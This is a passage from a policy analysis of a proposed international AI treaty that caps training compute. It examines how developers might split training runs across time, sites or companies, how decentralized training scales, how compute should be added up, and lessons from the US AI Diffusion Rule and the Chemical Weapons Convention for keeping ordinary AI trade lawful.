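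Contract terms can extend a duty beyond the first buyer. Since March 2024 the EU has required exporters of certain goods, including aircraft parts and the electronic components that Russia most needs for weapons, to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must report any breach to its government. The European Commission's model clause also commits the buyer to use its best efforts to keep later resellers from defeating the ban. This matters because a contract normally binds only those who sign it.

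Such a term would have done little to stop the company in the Super Micro case, which allegedly signed false documents. A penalty clause would have little effect on a shell company with no assets. Contract terms are more useful with honest distributors, because they give them a reason to question their own customers. The terms also let a seller cancel later deliveries without paying damages. For AI chips, each resale contract should repeat the duty and name the treaty's technical body among those to be notified. Otherwise the duty stops at the second buyer, who may be in C.

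The table sets out the kind of clause that suits each component.

| Component | Suitable clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval for each transfer, with a performance definition; safeguards or denial for non-parties; resale terms in contracts | About 200 hidden chips are enough for a run above the limit |
| Chip-making equipment, parts and servicing | An "especially designed" list in an annex; unanimous approval for new capacity | Either founder can block ordinary purchases, and general-purpose parts escape the list |
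| Weights sold privately | Ban on transfers to non-parties above a FLOP threshold, with approval before the file moves | Nobody can undo a breach, and B may never see it |
| Weights published openly | A separate, higher threshold | Too low a threshold stops open research, and too high a threshold lets D help C in public |
| Stolen weights | Security standards and a deadline for reporting losses | A may report a staged theft on time and meet the standard on paper |
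| Model outputs used for distillation | Ban on knowingly selling access for forbidden training; checks on large customers | Buyers can spread their questions over thousands of accounts |
| Training code and methods | Ban on assisting prohibited research | Engineers carry what they know to their next job |

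## How could the text stop a banned task from being divided into permitted pieces?

Company D can get past the limit while keeping its chips, weights and engineers at home, by doing the banned run in pieces, as with the four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This task-splitting is awkward to ban because honest developers routinely divide their work too. They stop a run to fix a fault and restart it a week later, rent chips from two cloud companies because neither has enough, or hand a model to specialists for its last stage of training.

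### What counts as one run

When D divides the work by time, lawyers will argue about whether the second run is new or a continuation of the first. The one-sentence treaty between A and B doesn't settle this. Scher and colleagues also set their limits per run, but two of their definitions make the limits harder for D to evade. If D's second run still counts as pre-training, the run that first sets a model's weights, it looks like part of the first, and the total is 3 × 10^24. If it counts as post-training, it is more than seven times the lower limit for post-training, 10^23.

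D could argue, however, that the post-training limit doesn't apply to its new model, because the drafters' notes explain the limit as one for models that existed before the agreement. The draft also has no rule for adding up several small post-training runs. Inspectors could still refuse to approve these runs, but the text should require inspectors to add them up.

Dividing a training run by site makes less legal difference. If D trains one model in sixty buildings at once, that is still one training run, because the draft defines a training run as one computational process. The run is plainly illegal, but B would have difficulty detecting it.

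Dividing a run between companies exposes a gap in the wording, which forbids A from letting any entity in its jurisdiction conduct a run above the limit. Suppose D and an unrelated firm, Company E, each do 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model. The total is above the limit, but each company can say that it conducted only half of the run. If E is in State C, A can add that half of the run took place outside its jurisdiction.

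D can also divide the task by technique, getting part of the model's capability from work that the limit doesn't count or counts at a lower rate. For example, if a treaty counted in 16-bit equivalents, each 8-bit operation would count as half an operation. The draft's definition of FLOP prevents this by using whichever is higher, the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations. Other techniques, such as using an existing model to train a new one, need their own counting rules.

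### Sixty groups of sixteen chips

The notes to the MIRI draft calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep undeclared, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 in two years. This assumes that they run at half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers. Two years is enough to discourage most people, but sixty groups with 16 chips each would have 960. If they trained one model together without any loss of efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $30 million, which many governments could afford.

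The draft treats chips as one covered cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers the sixty groups, which together form a cluster of 960 H100s that A must bring into declared facilities. The link-speed condition would not cover them if they used ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second, roughly 1/400 of the draft's figure.

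Article V also bars owners of undeclared chips from pooling them to exceed the limit, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. Parties may not break up a large cluster to avoid registering it. They must also make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, and the notes suggest watching any sale of more than one H100-equivalent. I suspect that monitoring sales would do more than the prohibitions. An inspector can see that chips share a building and can measure a link, but distant chips count as working together only because of what they are computing at the time. Chips in sixty separate rooms might operate as one cluster for 12 days and then stop.

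The condition also covers too much, because "workloads" are not limited to large training runs. Suppose three hospitals with eight H100s each jointly train a model to read X-rays, each using only its own patients' records, which it may not share. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list privacy as a benefit of training across sites, since private data never has to go to a central body. The hospitals have 24 chips between them, so they own a covered cluster even if the model takes only 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the limit. According to the notes, owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, which could mean moving the patients' data too. Drafters could fix this by treating chips at separate sites as one cluster only if their joint work will exceed the monitoring threshold.

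### How well training across distant sites works

Large companies already train across several sites, mainly because few places can supply gigawatts of electricity to one customer. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates the work, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. A treaty therefore can't treat the use of many sites as a sign of cheating.

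Kryś and colleagues use a different term, decentralised training, for runs in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. One such run, INTELLECT-1, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025, Epoch found that the largest decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than those behind leading models such as Grok 4. The decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch still thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips.

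That is reassuring for a rule aimed at the most powerful models, but much less so for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with suitable hardware could join. The run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit, by the method that gives Epoch's figure for INTELLECT-1 (six operations per parameter per token). Epoch had already estimated the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

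The model performs decently for its size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, a similar-sized model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparisons are not fully controlled, and the Meta model dates from 2023, so the result shows only that distance did not ruin the training.

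Estimates vary on how much efficiency is lost by training a model across distant sites. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Training processed data at 63 per cent of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster. Other projects use DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only occasionally. Epoch cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports no such loss for its newer version, at sizes up to 9 billion parameters.

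If the loss that Epoch cites kept growing at the same rate, sixty groups would need about 2.2 times as much computation as a single cluster, so they would take 27 days instead of 12 to produce the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP model. That is still far less than two years, so the drafters were right not to rely on this inefficiency.

Article VIII of the draft also restricts research into distributed training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This restriction could slow further improvement of the methods, but Avraham and colleagues have already published their code, and Lidin and colleagues have published their model's weights.

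### A company, an employee and chips in three countries

When a project crosses borders, each government may see only an ordinary payment, job or rental. Scher and colleagues wrote Article VIII(4) for that situation. It bans helping with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, procuring or supervising it, or by supplying controlled chips. The notes give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

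Suppose D is the company, its employee lives in B, and the chips are in C, which has joined the agreement. Without the list, A could say the research happened elsewhere, and C could say nobody there did any research. The list connects the research to A through funding and supervision, to B through the employee's work, and to C through hosting, so nobody has to decide where it took place, and no government can excuse itself by pointing to the other two.

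The wording doesn't quite achieve this. Paragraph 4 restricts only "Parties", and D's payment is D's act, not A's. Paragraph 3 requires each party to stop entities in its jurisdiction from conducting banned research, but neither paragraph clearly requires it to stop them from assisting it. A private data centre in C could therefore host the work while C's government claimed it had assisted nobody. The notes say each state should be responsible for preventing the individual activities, so the drafters presumably meant to cover this. Adding "or permit any person within its jurisdiction to do so" would make the text match the notes.

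The paragraph also covers only research that the technical body has classified as banned, not ordinary training runs or the less dangerous class that the draft calls controlled research. If D's employee trained a model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with methods already in common use, the work would hardly count as research. Article IV would have to cover it, and C could answer that the data centre hosted the run but did not conduct it.

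The simplest fix is to use the same verbs in the training article and apply them to "any part of" a run above the limit. The article would then cover Company E's half of a shared model as well as the data centre in C. The drafters should add a knowledge requirement, because a cloud company that hosts a twentieth of a run may not know about the rest.

### Counting later training and reused models

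A rule that adds pieces together must also define what to count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined two laws that apply when the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government revoked it in January 2025, so the paper's proposals for the order are now useful only as templates for other texts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk.

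The American order did not make clear whether fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, counted towards the total. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original computation. They proposed counting it from 15 per cent. D's second run is as large as its first, so it would count. But if D fine-tuned a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP using another 1.2 × 10^23, the addition would be only 13 per cent and would not count, although the total would be 1.02 × 10^24. Unless the rule adds successive rounds of fine-tuning together, a developer could also avoid it by splitting the work into rounds below 15 per cent, just as it could split training to stay under the original limit.

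Article 51(2) of the AI Act avoids that by counting the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to Recital 111, this includes computation used before release for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. D's four runs would therefore count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP without further argument.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address the separate question of when someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of its provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, such as 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. An AI treaty would need a similar fallback, since people often download weights without knowing how much computation went into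 them.

A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a fraction close to the EU's. It would have covered models above 10^26 operations and treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model from 3 × 10^25. The table applies the other rules to a model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Later training allowed before the rule applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP per run | The run is banned |
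| Pistillo and Villalobos' proposal | 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP (15 per cent) | The later training counts towards the total |
| EU cumulative count | None | All training before release counts towards the total |
| EU one-third test | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the modification |

The EU's one-third threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write the documentation. It is too high for a ban, since a developer could add 3 × 10^23 FLOP to a model already close to the limit.

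The contribution of a reused model is harder to count. Distillation and similar methods pass on some of the benefit of an old model's training without repeating the computation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting runs that use such methods at up to about ten times their actual computation. A run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP that relied on an existing model might then count as 2 × 10^24, and A would have to ban it. They also propose allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent when a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training. They acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, which makes the estimates a weak basis for a prohibition.

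The tenfold figure would be more useful for deciding which runs need inspection. A and B could require notice of any run above 10^23 FLOP that builds on another model, since ten times that amount reaches the 10^24 limit. The MIRI draft needs such a rule less because it requires inspection of every run above 10^22 FLOP.

Inference remains a gap. Pistillo and Villalobos report that developers can usually make up for about a hundred times less computation in training by using a hundred to a thousand times more than is optimal when the model answers. They want regulators to take this into account. But a treaty can't simply add inference to the training total, because ordinary use could soon pass the limit. On the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, a service that produced a trillion tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass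 the limit in five days.

### Adding the pieces together

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Their 1976 companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, also limits the combined yield of a group of explosions to 150 kilotons, unless the parties can measure each one separately. Explosions form a group if successive ones are no more than five seconds apart and their firing points can be connected by lines of no more than 40 kilometres each. Under such a rule, B would not have to prove why anyone fired them together. A test based on time and distance would not work for AI training, though, because D can save a model's weights and continue six months later on another continent.

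American banking law instead links transactions by the person behind them. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must treat several smaller ones as a single transaction if they know that the same person is behind them and the total passes $10,000 in one business day. Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is a separate crime called structuring. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among cloud providers. In 1994 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had settled a casino debt with cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. A counting rule avoids the problem of proving what someone knew or intended.

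A and B could count pieces of training as a single task if the same person controls them, if the developers share a plan, or if the pieces go into the same model. To test for common control, they could use the ownership tests for proxy developers.

| Case | Common control | Common plan | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D trains one model in four runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D and the unrelated Company E each do half of one model | No | Yes | Yes |
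| C's laboratory continues from weights that D published, without any contact | No | No | Yes |
| D trains twenty unrelated models of 10^23 FLOP each | Yes | No | No |
| Ten universities share data and code, and each trains its own model of 2 × 10^23 FLOP | No | Yes | No |

The last two cases each add up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has built a model above the limit. If control or a plan were enough to connect the pieces, the treaty would ban them anyway. The same-model test separates these cases from the first three, so the rule should start from it and use control and planning to decide who is responsible. The text might read:

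> All computation that contributes to a model's weights is part of one training run, regardless of who performs it, when or where. An earlier developer's computation does not count if the later developer is not under common control with the earlier one, shares no plan with it and adds no more than 10^23 FLOP in total. No Party shall conduct, fund, procure, host or supply chips for any part of a training run above the limit, or permit any person within its jurisdiction to do so, with knowledge or reason to know that the run will exceed the limit.

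The first sentence covers D's four runs, the sixty groups of chips, and the model that D and E share. The second lets people adapt published models, including those above the limit, and takes its figure from the post-training limit in the MIRI draft. The third protects D if it sells weights honestly and a stranger later takes the model past the limit, but not if D's sales staff knew the buyer had booked enough chips to do so. The rule does not cover a state that spreads a project over several separate models and uses them side by side. A common-plan test would, but it would also catch the ten universities, so the catch-all is a better place to deal with such projects.

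### Who does the adding

Applying the rule requires knowing the total, but D, E and a cloud company in C may each know only their own part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on computation figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

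The treaty should therefore require every developer to keep a running total for each model and pass it on with the weights. Cloud companies should report large customers' chip-hours to the treaty's technical body, which could add them up across companies and countries. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to issue warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The fractions would have to be low, because D could otherwise use a fifth of the limit at each of five companies without triggering a warning.

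Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that each data centre keep a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work, and the operator would show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several sites could share a run.

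On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. Epoch puts the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which together could do that much work in about a minute. No worldwide ledger of chip use will ever be exact enough to reveal a gap that small, so inspectors would need to look for connected gaps in the records, such as several data centres whose operators can't account for their chip use during the same two weeks.

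In an open collaboration, the duty to count and report computation could fall on whoever controls admission. By the same six-operation method, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, but the average contributor did less than a hundredth of that threshold. Making each owner of a graphics card file a report would be unreasonable. Inspectors also could not approve such a run on site, as the draft requires, because it has no single training facility. But Pluralis, the company that organised the run, operated a service that admitted each new participant, so it could have been given the duty to report. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, although some developers want to build one. If they succeed, there may be no organiser to hold responsible.

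### A model that its makers may not update

Even with the same-model test, the rule would catch some honest work. Suppose universities in A and B train an open model together, with volunteers contributing chips as they did to Pluralis-8B. The first version takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the technical body approves it. Every year the universities train the same model with another 10^23 FLOP to update it on recent events and new scientific papers, and they publish everything.

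The fourth update brings the total to exactly 10^24 FLOP, and the fifth is illegal. All the earlier computation counts because the universities share a plan and are updating the same model. Much of the later training may have replaced outdated knowledge without making the model more capable in any way that worries B. A stranger with no connection to the universities could still download the model and do the same update lawfully.

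Giving the original developers a fresh allowance of 10^23 FLOP every year would solve the universities' problem, but D would have the same allowance for every model it owns. Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, subject to a veto by either founding state. An exception for one named model and one year's update would suit the universities better than a general exception, but they would have to reapply each year, and either the United States or China could veto it without giving a reason.

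## How can ordinary AI commerce stay lawful?

Universities that have to ask permission for every yearly update are running a large training project, but most AI trade is much smaller. A hospital buys a server, a bank subscribes to a chatbot, or an engineer takes a job abroad. If A and B required approval for all of this, Company D would find it hard to evade their treaty, but both governments would soon face pressure to drop the requirement. The United States designed a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later.

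### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS (2025) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and the chances of approval depended on which of three groups the buyer's country belonged to.

Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the favoured group. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. BIS would presume denial of licences for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed chips reached that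 total, and would then refuse. A government that gave the United States assurances could at most double its quota. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were outside the favoured group, as were Israel and Switzerland.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS also controlled the weights of closed models, which are models with private weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in the treaty between A and B. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips. A French developer would have needed American permission to send its own weights to a customer in Lisbon, and BIS would have presumed denial.

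BIS's rule exempted open models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The threshold for closed models would also have risen with each stronger open release, because BIS did not want to control a model that was no better than a free one. That is sensible in an export rule, but in A's treaty with B, D could make the private sale of every weaker model lawful by publishing one strong model. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 are already public, so such a threshold would start above the treaty's limit.

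Much of the rule consists of exemptions meant to spare ordinary trade. Outside the embargoed countries, a buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres also needed no licence, and manufacturers could move chips freely between factories and warehouses. American law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's country. The rule waived that restriction for model weights if the employee had a permanent job with a company from the favoured group.

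Large cloud companies could apply for approval to build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. To get approval for data centres in any country, companies from the favoured group had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power inside the group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Approved companies could sell online access to their models and rent out chips for inference without restriction.

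### Four months of objections

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) noted that BIS issued the rule despite warnings from many American technology companies that it would harm them. Nvidia and Oracle attacked it publicly, and Microsoft argued that countries subject to a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted a smaller licence-free allowance because smugglers could spread their orders among many buyers.

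Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised a replacement.

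Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so there are no figures on how it would have affected trade. It is better evidence of how governments react to being ranked. Most countries would probably have bought far fewer than 50,000 H100s in three years, so the quota itself would have restricted them little, but BIS had ranked Portugal below Spain without accusing it of anything. The quota would have mattered more where Chinese developers later rented chips. ChinaTalk's analysts counted roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents added in Johor and Batam in 2026, seven times the combined quotas of Malaysia and Indonesia, although approved companies had separate allowances.

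A and B can avoid ranking their allies by basing each state's treatment on what it has agreed to do. The MIRI draft distinguishes between states that have joined and states that have not, and its drafters want every state to join.

For the next year and a half, BIS relied on older controls. Chips needed a licence if they were going to about 40 countries or to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November 2026 rule on rented chips then formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on weights, the low-volume allowance and the approved-user scheme for data centres. BIS kept the exemption for manufacturers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

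The new rule keeps the licence requirement for the 40 or so countries already covered and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It sets a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. It makes exceptions in these six countries for certain American or pre-approved companies. In the remaining countries most buyers can get chips without a licence, but data centres everywhere have to know who their customers are. Even this narrower rule disrupts some trade with friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that chip designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so factories need a licence to hand over these designers' most advanced chips unless BIS has already approved the designer.

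### Permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the much older chemical industry by exempting toxic chemicals held for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement. Under Article II, the types and quantities held must also fit the purpose. For example, factories now make millions of tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics, although it killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

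The condition on quantities gives inspectors something to check besides intentions. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both printing ink and mustard gas. A few tonnes of it would be normal for an ink maker, but several hundred tonnes would be suspicious if the company had no ink customers. A and B could likewise permit any use of AI chips except training above the limit, as long as the number of chips and the speed of their links fit the declared use. A weather office in C would then have to explain why it had 50,000 chips, but not why it had 500.

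A government might stretch a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, and the convention's parties did not decide until December 2021, with Russia voting against, that law enforcement does not cover spraying such drugs. If A's treaty permitted training for "national security" or "safety research", A's army could use those terms as an excuse for prohibited training. A data centre can also change what its chips do at any time, whereas a factory uses up its phosgene. The test therefore has to apply for as long as the chips work, not only when C buys them.

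### Article XI and the Australia Group

Poorer states feared that the Chemical Weapons Convention would become a reason to refuse them chemicals. Article XI therefore commits the parties to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. They may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and impede trade in chemicals for permitted purposes, and they must review their existing trade rules.

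The parties have argued about Article XI ever since. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons with the help of Western exports, a number of states formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls. Iran and others say that the group's controls on fellow parties violate the article. The group's members reply that they are carrying out their duty under the convention never to help anyone acquire chemical weapons.

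An AI treaty would immediately raise the same argument. With a clause like Article XI, China could describe every American refusal to sell it chips as a breach, and the United States would presumably not sign. A state could also use the clause to buy chips and then leave the treaty. The MIRI draft doesn't go that far. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but a preamble creates no duty, and the draft's presumption of approval for chip sales between parties leaves room to refuse. A and B could promise that no measure taken under the treaty will restrict trade more than verification requires. D could then cite that standard against an inspector, but B would gain no right to any particular chip.

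### The Iranian procurement channel

Another way to protect trade is to send sensitive sales through one office. Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, a state whose company wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear-related goods sent a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group of the deal's participants, including Iran, had 20 working days to review it. Members who did not respond were counted as consenting, but a single objection could stop the proposal unless two members asked a higher body to reconsider it. The exporting state also had to secure the right to check where and how the buyer used the goods.

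Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first several years. That low number doesn't show that the procedure was at fault, because companies worried about other American sanctions, banks avoided Iranian payments, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The arrangement collapsed when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025.

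For chips, a channel would help most with large sales to C, since the seller would have a dated approval to show if anyone complained later. But if C got approval for 5,000 chips for its hospitals and smuggled in 5,000 more, it could use the same papers to account for both batches, unless each approval listed serial numbers. A could also exploit the rule that silence means consent by submitting 2,000 proposals in a week and letting the deadline pass on most of them. Without a deadline, though, B could hold up A's trade by not answering. A reasonable compromise is to let silence approve small sales and require a decision, with reasons, on large ones. In either case B would learn who A's customers are, which many companies would dislike more than the delay.

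### Floors and approved users

A size floor exempts transactions too small to matter, and how small that is depends on the ban. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the 1,700 H100s that BIS allowed each buyer without a licence would take nearly two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold BIS used for model weights. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take about as long to reach 10^24 FLOP, because both the number of chips and the amount of compute are about a hundred times smaller. If A and B copied the American floor but kept their own limit of 10^24 FLOP, a buyer in C could pass that limit in a week with one year's allowance.

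Evaders can also combine many small purchases. BIS counted each buyer's chips at the level of its ultimate parent company, so one owner couldn't get a larger allowance by buying through twenty subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have bought more than the country's whole quota, because exempt shipments didn't count towards it. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which WilmerHale observes is less than half the old allowance. However, the new threshold applies to what a data centre rents to Chinese and other embargoed companies, not to what a buyer imports.

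The Chemical Weapons Convention uses floors more safely. A plant has to declare phosgene production only above 30 tonnes a year, and routine inspections begin above 200 tonnes, but making even a gram as a weapon is illegal. A and B could likewise let small sales go ahead without forms, while applying the ban on knowingly supplying a forbidden run to sales of any size.

Approved-user schemes work best for companies that buy often. BIS planned to check a company once and then rely on reports every six months, with customer lists from some companies. Those companies also had to show that their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. These schemes are risky because a company's owners, managers and customers can change after it is approved. The prosecutions over Super Micro's servers concern an established supplier, so a good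 record offers limited reassurance. Approval should therefore lapse when control of the company changes, and approved companies should still have to ask what their large customers are doing.

Companies need protection against losing approval for political reasons. In August 2025 the United States cancelled the approved status of the chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, and later gave them yearly licences instead. Approved status would be worth investing in if governments gave written reasons and several months' notice before withdrawing it.

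### Medical models and shopping recommendations

Drafters can also exempt whole sectors. Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can permit training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Article VIII(2) permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. These provisions matter because the draft defines AI very broadly. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

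D could exploit a sector exemption by labelling a broadly capable model "medical". Suppose it trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on journals, textbooks and conversations between doctors and patients. The model would learn a great deal about medicine, and probably also how to argue, plan and write software. The exemption should therefore depend on the training data and on what the trained model can do. A model trained only on X-ray images raises little concern. Inspectors can use the draft's right to request copies of a text model during training and test whether it is becoming generally capable.

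The American exemption for recommendation systems is tighter. It covers only tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and excludes any that generate new content. The data centre may not provide its restricted customers with computing for any other purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. But the same chips could still be used overnight to train a language model, and the exporter's report would look the same, so an exemption of this kind needs occasional checks on what the chips are computing.

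### Five everyday transactions

How much a treaty disrupts ordinary trade depends heavily on a few words in its main clause. A broad version might forbid each party to take, or to let anyone in its jurisdiction take, "any action that could contribute" to a training run above the limit outside the treaty's territory. This is close to the "could lead to" wording that the Soviet Union proposed in 1975. A narrow version might forbid supplying chips, computing or model weights "with knowledge or reason to know" that the recipient will use them for such a run.

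| Transaction | Broad clause | Narrow clause | What the narrow clause could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up from A rents eight H100s in C for a month | Doubtful, since they could be part of a larger group | Lawful | A developer that rents small lots from many companies |
| A cloud company from A opens a data centre in C with 5,000 H100s | Forbidden, since a customer could train above the limit there | Lawful if the company checks its large customers | A customer with a convincing cover story |
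| A university in C fine-tunes an open model that D published | Doubtful for D, since its weights could help someone exceed the limit | Lawful | A state laboratory that has a secret arrangement with D |
| An engineer leaves D for a company in C | Forbidden if A could have stopped her | Lawful | Training methods that she remembers |
| D sells a bank in C access to a finished model | Doubtful, since the bank could train another model on the answers | Lawful | Distillation through thousands of small accounts |

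The broad clause does not clearly permit any of the five. A cautious company would ask its government for permission each time, so the treaty would create something like the Diffusion Rule without the exemptions BIS wrote into it.

Eight H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the start-up is no threat by itself. If A had joined the MIRI draft, the start-up would still have to report a run that used all eight chips for the whole month, because the run would pass the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold after about 15 days. That seems a heavy duty for so small a customer. Drafters could let the start-up file a short form instead of sending inspectors to C.

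The data centre is the hardest of the five cases, because 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over two days. Under the Diffusion Rule, a shipment of that size would have used about a tenth of C's quota, even if every customer were a hospital. The narrow clause leaves the company free to build, but "reason to know" is too vague for its staff to follow. The treaty could make that standard specific with a safe harbour, a description of conduct that it declares lawful in advance. The company would be safe if it identified its customers, kept records of chip use, and asked for an explanation once a customer had used 28,000 H100-hours, enough for 10^23 FLOP.

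Like the narrow clause, the Diffusion Rule would allow the university's fine-tuning, because BIS did not control open weights. For controlled models, BIS allowed approved companies to fine-tune with up to 25 per cent of the original training computation. That allowance is generous for a treaty. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could be fine-tuned with another 2.25 × 10^23, which would take the total past the limit.

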